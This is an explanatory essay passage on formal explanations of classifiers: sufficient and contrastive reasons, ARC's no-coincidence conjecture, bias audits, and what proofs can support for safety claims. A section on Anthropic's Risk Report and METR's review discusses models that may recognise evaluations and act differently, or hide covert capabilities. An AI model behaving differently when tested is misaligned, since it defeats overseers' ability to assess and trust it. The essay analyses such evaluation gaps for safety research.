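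A bound on accuracy is also weaker than a sufficiency claim. If one of the four numbers is 63, that number alone should be sufficient for the output 63, whatever the other three are. This claim covers 262,144 sequences for a given position. A proof of 95.3% accuracy allows about 790,000 errors, so the bound could hold even if the model failed on all of those sequences.

Later work has made progress on small problems. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, and used a more detailed explanation to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. The paper itself aims to avoid writing each proof by hand, and outlines how to turn a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one set of features.

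The proof bounds the crosscoder's error layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the previous error by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch a difference, then adds the new error. If every layer could stretch differences threefold, ten layers would multiply the first error by 59,049. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single processing step but not for the full model.

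### The no-coincidence conjecture

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, hopes that these arguments can be short even where proofs can't. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this hope into a conjecture, inspired by the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

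The conjecture is about circuits in the older sense of networks of logic gates. A circuit C is reversible if no gate ever gives the same output for two different inputs. It takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string π, such that:

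1. For every C with property P, V accepts C together with some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no π that makes V accept.

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random shuffle. If n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of getting none is roughly 10^−445. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The conjecture implies that every circuit with the property has some feature that can be identified with a short string.

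Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. If the second condition ruled out every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random circuits, V could check short proofs of P for any circuit, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The weaker version could be true even if NP and coNP differ, but acceptance by V would then be only evidence that a circuit has the property, not proof. For example, ARC estimates that a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has property P with a probability of about 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, and there may be no other difference between those circuits and the rest, so V will probably also accept many that lack it.

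One objection is that some coincidences happen for no reason, because there are so many places to look. Jacob Hilton of ARC accepts this for mild coincidences. Ten bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance, around ten should occur by luck. The principle is meant to apply only when coincidences are much more frequent than this kind of calculation predicts.

The formal statement might also be true for the uninteresting reason that V can test circuits by sampling inputs, without any explanation. ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could test those by running a few random inputs. ARC chose property P partly to prevent this, but concedes that a cleverer sampling method might still work.

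Readers also asked whether the 99% should refer only to random circuits without property P. Hilton replied that this should make little difference, because random circuits almost never have the property, and that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if they often did. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* uses the restricted version and shows that this version implies much stronger ones under an extra assumption.

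The conjecture concerns logic circuits, not trained networks, and even if it is true, it doesn't provide a way to find the string π. ARC regards a network's low error on its training data as a similar coincidence that must have an explanation, though not necessarily one that people could understand. ARC says it might lose faith in that belief and change its research direction if the conjecture turned out to be false.

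The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved on to what its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the Matching Sampling Principle. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes ARC's current goal as developing methods that predict the distribution of a network's outputs from its internal structure and are guaranteed to be at least as accurate as sampling.

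## Which safety claims each kind can support

A safety claim about a classifier is usually about its inputs. Some claims, such as "someone who tampers with sensor 1 can prevent the shutdown", are about one possible input. Others, such as "the plant shuts down whenever both pressure sensors read high", are about every input of a certain form. Some combine the two, such as "whatever the sensors read, an operator can reverse the decision".

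| Claim about the plant | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| When sensor 3 reads low and the rest high, changing sensor 1 can prevent the shutdown. | One witness, (0,1,0,1) | A proof that no change to sensor 1 works |
| The plant shuts down whenever sensors 1 and 2 read high. | A proof covering every such input | One counterexample |
| Whatever the readings, changing some of sensors 1, 2 and 3 can reverse the decision. | A rule for choosing the change, with a proof that it always works | One input, with a proof that no permitted change works there |

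Calling a system "robust", "tamper-proof" or "unbiased" is usually a claim about all inputs, namely that no witness of a certain kind exists. For example, by the complement rule, "nobody can prevent the shutdown by tampering with sensor 1 alone" means that the other three sensors are sufficient for the shutdown.

"No input in this region gives an unsafe output" is also a claim about all inputs in the region, so one counterexample refutes it, but it can be weaker than sufficiency. A collision-avoidance network might switch from advising a gentle turn to advising a sharp one, and both might be safe. The fixed features are then not sufficient for the original advice, but they are enough to rule out unsafe advice. To state the safety claim exactly, we replace "f(x) = f(v)" with "f(x) is a safe class".

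### Local and global claims

Bassan and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one instance, from global ones, which must hold for every instance. A set S is globally sufficient if it is sufficient whichever input we take as the instance:

> for all x and z, the input that takes S from x and the other features from z gets the class f(x).

S is globally contrastive if it is contrastive whichever input we take as the instance:

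For every input x, there is a z such that replacing x's values for the features in S with z's values changes the class from f(x).

In the plant, {1,2} is sufficient for the shutdown at (1,1,1,1), but it isn't globally sufficient, because at (1,0,0,0) the plant keeps running and raising sensors 3 and 4 would shut it down. Only the set of all four sensors is globally sufficient, because each sensor can change the decision by itself for some combination of the other readings.

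One decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons. But Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that a classifier with yes-or-no features has exactly one minimal globally sufficient set. It contains exactly the features that can change the class alone on some input. If one of these were left out, two inputs could agree on the set but get different classes. The other features never change the class one at a time, so changing several of them in turn can't change it either.

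This uniqueness makes some global questions easier than the local versions. For ReLU networks, the paper gives these results:

| Question | For one decision | For all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Is S sufficient? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does changing feature i alone change the class? | Fast | coNP-complete |
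| Is feature i absent from every minimal sufficient set? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Π₂ᵖ is the mirror image of Σ₂ᵖ and contains questions of the form "for every x, is there a y such that...?".

The last row implies that, in the worst case, a bank will find it harder to show that the postcode appears in no sufficient reason for one refusal than to show that the postcode never affects any decision. A critic can refute the claim about all decisions with two applications that differ only in postcode and get different answers. To refute the claim about one refusal, the critic has to produce a sufficient reason that includes the postcode, and proving that it is sufficient may itself be hard.

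For perceptrons, global claims can be harder to check than claims about one decision. Checking whether a feature set S is sufficient for one decision only requires testing the worst completion, but that completion depends on the instance, and checking sufficiency for all instances is coNP-complete. For a single decision tree, a fast algorithm can answer all four global questions. To check global sufficiency, for example, it compares every pair of leaves with different classes and looks for two inputs, one reaching each leaf, that agree on S.

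### When every input needs its own witness

The claim that an operator can always reverse the plant's decision with sensors 1, 2 and 3 means that {1,2,3} is globally contrastive. Unlike a contrastive explanation for one set of readings, this claim can't be proved with a single witness, because different readings call for different changes. Whatever the readings, the operator can reverse the decision by setting sensors 1 and 2 high if the plant is running, or sensors 1 and 3 low if it has shut down. Access to sensors 1 and 3 alone would not be enough, because the operator couldn't cause a shutdown while sensors 2 and 4 read low.

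Once someone supplies such a rule, the claim becomes that the rule reverses the decision on every input. A single failure refutes that claim, but another rule might still work. To refute the original claim, a critic has to find an input and show that no permitted change reverses the decision there. With three yes-or-no features, showing this takes at most seven runs, but with 40 it could take about a trillion.

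For ReLU networks, checking whether a set of features is globally contrastive is Π₂ᵖ-complete. The hardness proof starts from a standard Π₂ᵖ-complete problem. Given a formula F with two groups of variables, u and w, the problem is to decide whether every setting of u has some setting of w that makes F true. The corresponding network takes u, w and an on-off switch as inputs, and outputs 1 if F is true and the switch is on, and 0 otherwise. Only w and the switch may change. Turning the switch off changes an output of 1 to 0, but changing 0 to 1 requires a setting of w that makes F true for the current u. The set containing w and the switch is therefore globally contrastive exactly when every u has such a w.

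Claims that people can always override or correct a system have this form. A demonstration in which an operator overrides the system ten times proves only that the override worked in those ten cases.

### A worked case: biased decisions

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, can change the decision. In one of their examples, gender and hometown are protected, and a classifier admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown.

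| Applicant | Good grades | Passed exam | Male | Rich hometown | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | yes | no | yes | yes | admit |
| Scott | yes | no | yes | no | admit |
| Heather | yes | no | no | yes | admit |
| Nancy | yes | no | no | no | reject |
| Lisa | yes | yes | no | yes | admit |

Bob's admission has two sufficient reasons. One is that he has good grades and is male, and the other is that he has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. Both of these reasons contain one, so the decision to admit Bob is biased.

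The theorem follows from the hitting-set duality. If every sufficient reason contains a protected feature, the set of protected features hits all of them. The sets that hit every sufficient reason are the contrastive sets, so changing only protected features can alter the decision. The converse holds by the same argument. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* gives the contrastive version of the criterion, in which a decision is biased exactly when one of its contrastive explanations contains only protected features. For Bob, that explanation is {male, rich hometown}, because Nancy's application differs from his only in those two features and gets a different decision.

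The two versions are equivalent, but an auditor needs only Nancy's application to use the contrastive one, whereas using the other requires knowing all the sufficient reasons. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) calls knowing them all impractical when there are exponentially many.

An incomplete list of sufficient reasons can also make a fair decision look biased. Darwiche and Hirth consider a classifier that outputs 1 if (X and Z) or (Y and not Z) is true. When all three features are 1, the sufficient reasons are {X,Z} and {X,Y}, but some algorithms find only the first. If Z is protected, the incomplete list suggests bias. Running the classifier once with Z changed to 0 corrects the mistake, because the output is still 1. Darwiche and Hirth avoid the problem by computing a formula that represents all the reasons at once. The classifier must first be converted into a circuit of a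 suitable form, and computing the formula then takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

**Showing that a decision is unbiased.** A single altered application generally can't show that a decision is unbiased. An auditor has to show that the unprotected features together are sufficient for the decision, or find a smaller sufficient set without protected features. Lisa's good grades and exam pass are such a set, so her admission is unbiased. When there are few protected features, the check is easy even without a verifier. An auditor has to run only three altered applications for two yes-or-no protected features, but 1,023 for ten.

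To prove that the classifier as a whole is unbiased, the auditor would have to rule out bias for every possible applicant. A single sufficient reason can prove that the classifier is biased, even if the decision it explains is unbiased. Lisa's admission, for example, has a second sufficient reason, good grades and a rich hometown. Because this reason is minimal, good grades alone can't guarantee admission, so the classifier must reject some applicant with good grades. If that applicant had a rich hometown instead, the classifier would have to admit them. Nancy and Heather are such a pair, differing only in hometown. Darwiche and Hirth use this argument to prove that a classifier is biased exactly when some sufficient reason for one of its decisions contains a protected feature.

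Under this definition, a proof of no bias rules out only direct dependence on features listed as protected. A bank that ignores ethnicity but refuses everyone from certain postcodes would pass, unless postcode is also listed.

### What a failed search shows

Suppose an auditor tests Bob's admission by changing one protected feature at a time. Changing Bob's gender gives Heather's application, and changing the hometown gives Scott's. The classifier admits both, so the auditor finds no bias, although there is some. It shows only when both features are changed at once, so repeating the two tests would not reveal it.

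Failing to find a contrastive explanation is evidence that none exists only to the extent that the search would probably have found one. Suppose that before the search, an auditor thinks it equally likely that a witness exists and that none does:

| Chance that the search finds a witness if one exists | Probability that one exists, after finding none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
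| 99% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% |

The last row describes a complete search by a correct verifier, which proves sufficiency. Random sampling instead supports the conclusion that failures are rare under the chosen distribution. When people direct a search by hand or with heuristics, usually nobody knows which row applies. They can estimate this by planting known flaws and counting how many the search finds, but planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

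### An empirical example: Anthropic's risk report

Companies that build large language models face a similar problem when they argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its models. Roughly, a misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training processes used for these models, and an assessment of the models' alignment. It rates such misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground separately. Just as a second search adds little if it would miss the same witnesses as the first, the four grounds together support a stronger conclusion only if they would not all miss the same misalignment.

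METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They doubted, in effect, that the search belonged near the bottom of the table.

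Some concrete examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check these examples, so they can't use them as witnesses. The review was also relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during the publication review.

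The comparison with formal explanations holds only for the inference from "we looked and found nothing" to "there is probably nothing there". Nobody has defined misalignment as a property of a network's inputs and outputs that a verifier could check, so the theorems about sufficiency don't apply to it. Anthropic also claims that harm is unlikely rather than impossible, so one misaligned output wouldn't refute the claim. Anthropic argues separately in its report that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

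Anthropic lists several ways its own search might fail. One is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, "this is a test" is in effect a feature that the search holds fixed. However many tests the evaluators run, they cover only inputs with that feature, while the claim is about inputs without it. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. This matters for METR's conclusion too, because the case for limited capabilities depends partly on failed attempts to find greater ones.

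Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the problem starts before any audit, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make structured claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may show only that training taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Formal methods can't yet fill this gap for large models, but a company can still state, before testing a claim, what result would count against it.

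### Inputs that could never occur

Exact definitions count every combination of allowed feature values, including a ten-year-old with a doctorate. Critics object that such an unrealistic counterexample shouldn't invalidate an explanation.

The objection matters for the exact tests of Anchors, which treated all inputs as possible. Marques-Silva reports results for boosted trees on five datasets. On four of them, more than 80% of the explanations were not sufficient, and on two of those four the figure was more than 99%. On the fifth, it was only 3%. Later tests used background knowledge inferred from the data to exclude some inputs, and their results were less negative on average.

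We can build such constraints into the definitions by replacing "all inputs" with "all possible inputs". The hitting-set duality still holds if both kinds of explanation use the same restriction, because a possible counterexample to sufficiency is still a witness for a contrastive set. Suppose again that the plant's two pressure sensors always agree. At (1,1,1,1), the sufficient reasons for the shutdown are then {1}, {2} and {3,4}, because a high reading on one pressure sensor guarantees a high reading on the other. The contrastive explanations become {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}. The restriction can therefore shorten sufficient reasons and lengthen contrastive explanations.

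Whether the shorter reasons are safe to rely on depends on where the constraint comes from. If a program stores marital status as five yes-or-no features and always sets exactly one of them to yes, an input with two yeses can't reach the classifier. But a shutdown system has to work when a sensor breaks, so its safety case shouldn't assume that the sensors agree. A constraint inferred from 10,000 records may not hold for inputs outside that sample.

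Constraints can also hide bias. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman on maternity leave. Changing only her gender would produce a man on maternity leave. If we exclude that input as impossible, the refusal can't count as gender bias under Darwiche and Hirth's definition, even if the bank refuses everyone on maternity leave. Adding maternity leave to the protected features would fix this case, but someone first has to notice its connection to gender.

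### Long reasons and narrow guarantees

Exact sufficient reasons can be too long to read. Bassan and colleagues report the common criticism that their strict definitions make explanations excessively large or uninformative. The problem is worse for global explanations, because leaving out a feature amounts to claiming that it never matters. Marques-Silva, who defends exact methods, also objects to redundant features, partly because people can keep only a few concepts in mind.

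Many safety claims can be supported without a short explanation. An engineer who wants to know whether high pressure always causes a shutdown already has the set {1,2} and only needs to check it, which is easier than finding a smallest set. But a reason that fixes hundreds of pixels is both hard to read and narrow, because it covers fewer inputs with each extra feature it fixes.

A long reason can still be informative. If the shortest set that guarantees a decision has 200 features, the model depends on many details, and a five-feature summary would hide this. Allowing a 1% failure rate may give a shorter set, but that set would no longer guarantee the decision.

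**From one decision to deployment.** A sufficient reason is derived from one instance but covers every input that has the same values for the chosen features. Darwiche and Hirth point out that two decisions that share a sufficient reason must be the same. In the plant, {1,2} and {3,4} together cover all seven combinations of readings that cause a shutdown, so proving that each is sufficient guarantees that the plant will shut down whenever it should.

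Coverage is rarely so good. If a classifier has 300 yes-or-no features and a sufficient reason holds 20 of them fixed, the proof covers 2^280 inputs, about one in a million of all possible inputs. With continuous features, a proof that holds income at exactly $40,000 doesn't cover an applicant with $40,001, unless the explanation allows a range. A proof restricted to small changes covers even less. Developers can measure how much a set of proofs matters in practice by counting how many deployment inputs it covers, though this count is empirical and may change.

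Unlike a test score, a proof stays valid for all the inputs it covers, even if the mix of inputs changes or an attacker picks the worst one. It no longer applies after retraining, because the new weights define a different classifier.

### Pixels, tokens and harm

A proof can address a harm only if someone can write that harm as a property of inputs and outputs. This works well when the features are physical quantities. A proof that a collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" in a certain region is close to what pilots care about. With images, a proof that slight changes to pixels can't change the classification doesn't cover stickers, fog or unusual camera angles.

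Language models take tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produce more tokens. Whether an answer would help someone make a weapon depends on its meaning, and no known formula over tokens captures that. Developers can instead use a second model to label answers as harmful or harmless, but then a proof covers only the answers that model labels as harmful and doesn't rule out harmful answers it mislabels as harmless.

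Contrastive claims are easier to support when harm is hard to define. A researcher who finds a rewording that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon can show the answer to an expert, who will recognise the danger without a formal definition. To prove that no rewording will do this, a researcher needs a formal definition in advance, because a verifier has to apply it to answers that nobody will read.

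### Exact guarantees or measured confidence

Marques-Silva makes the strongest case for exact explanations. He argues that where catastrophic failures are possible, people should not use explanations that ignore the model's inner workings or scores based on Shapley values, because both can mislead them. In his 2024 survey, he adds that trustworthy systems need rigorous definitions and computation, as well as certified results. He also warns against giving up because of worst-case theorems. The simplex algorithm for linear programming takes exponential time in the worst case but rarely does in practice, and programs that solve logical formulas have improved enormously over two decades.

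The case against relies partly on limits that supporters of exact methods acknowledge. Huang and Marques-Silva say the field's main challenge is explaining deep networks, and that the size of explanations is another. They also doubt that methods for computing probabilistic explanations will scale to deep networks, so relaxing the guarantee doesn't easily solve the problem. The average over a fixed dataset is an easier case. Bassan and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can then find a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest.

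An accurate statement such as "99% of these completions keep the class" can be enough where rare failures are tolerable, so it suits a film recommender much better than a reactor shutdown system. Exact proofs are often feasible for a controller with a few sensors and a small network, and developers should have a good reason for doing without them. Nobody can yet supply such proofs for the largest language models, so safety claims about those models depend on the quality of the empirical evidence.

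In some systems, developers can get an exact guarantee without explaining the large model. Suppose a language model advises on running the plant, and a simple controller shuts the plant down if both pressure sensors read high or the model recommends it. The model's recommendation is then one of the controller's features, and high readings from both sensors are sufficient for a shutdown whatever the model recommends. The proof takes one line, however large the model is. This works because the model can cause harm only through a simple controller. It wouldn't work for a chatbot whose text is itself harmful, unless a filter could recognise every dangerous answer.
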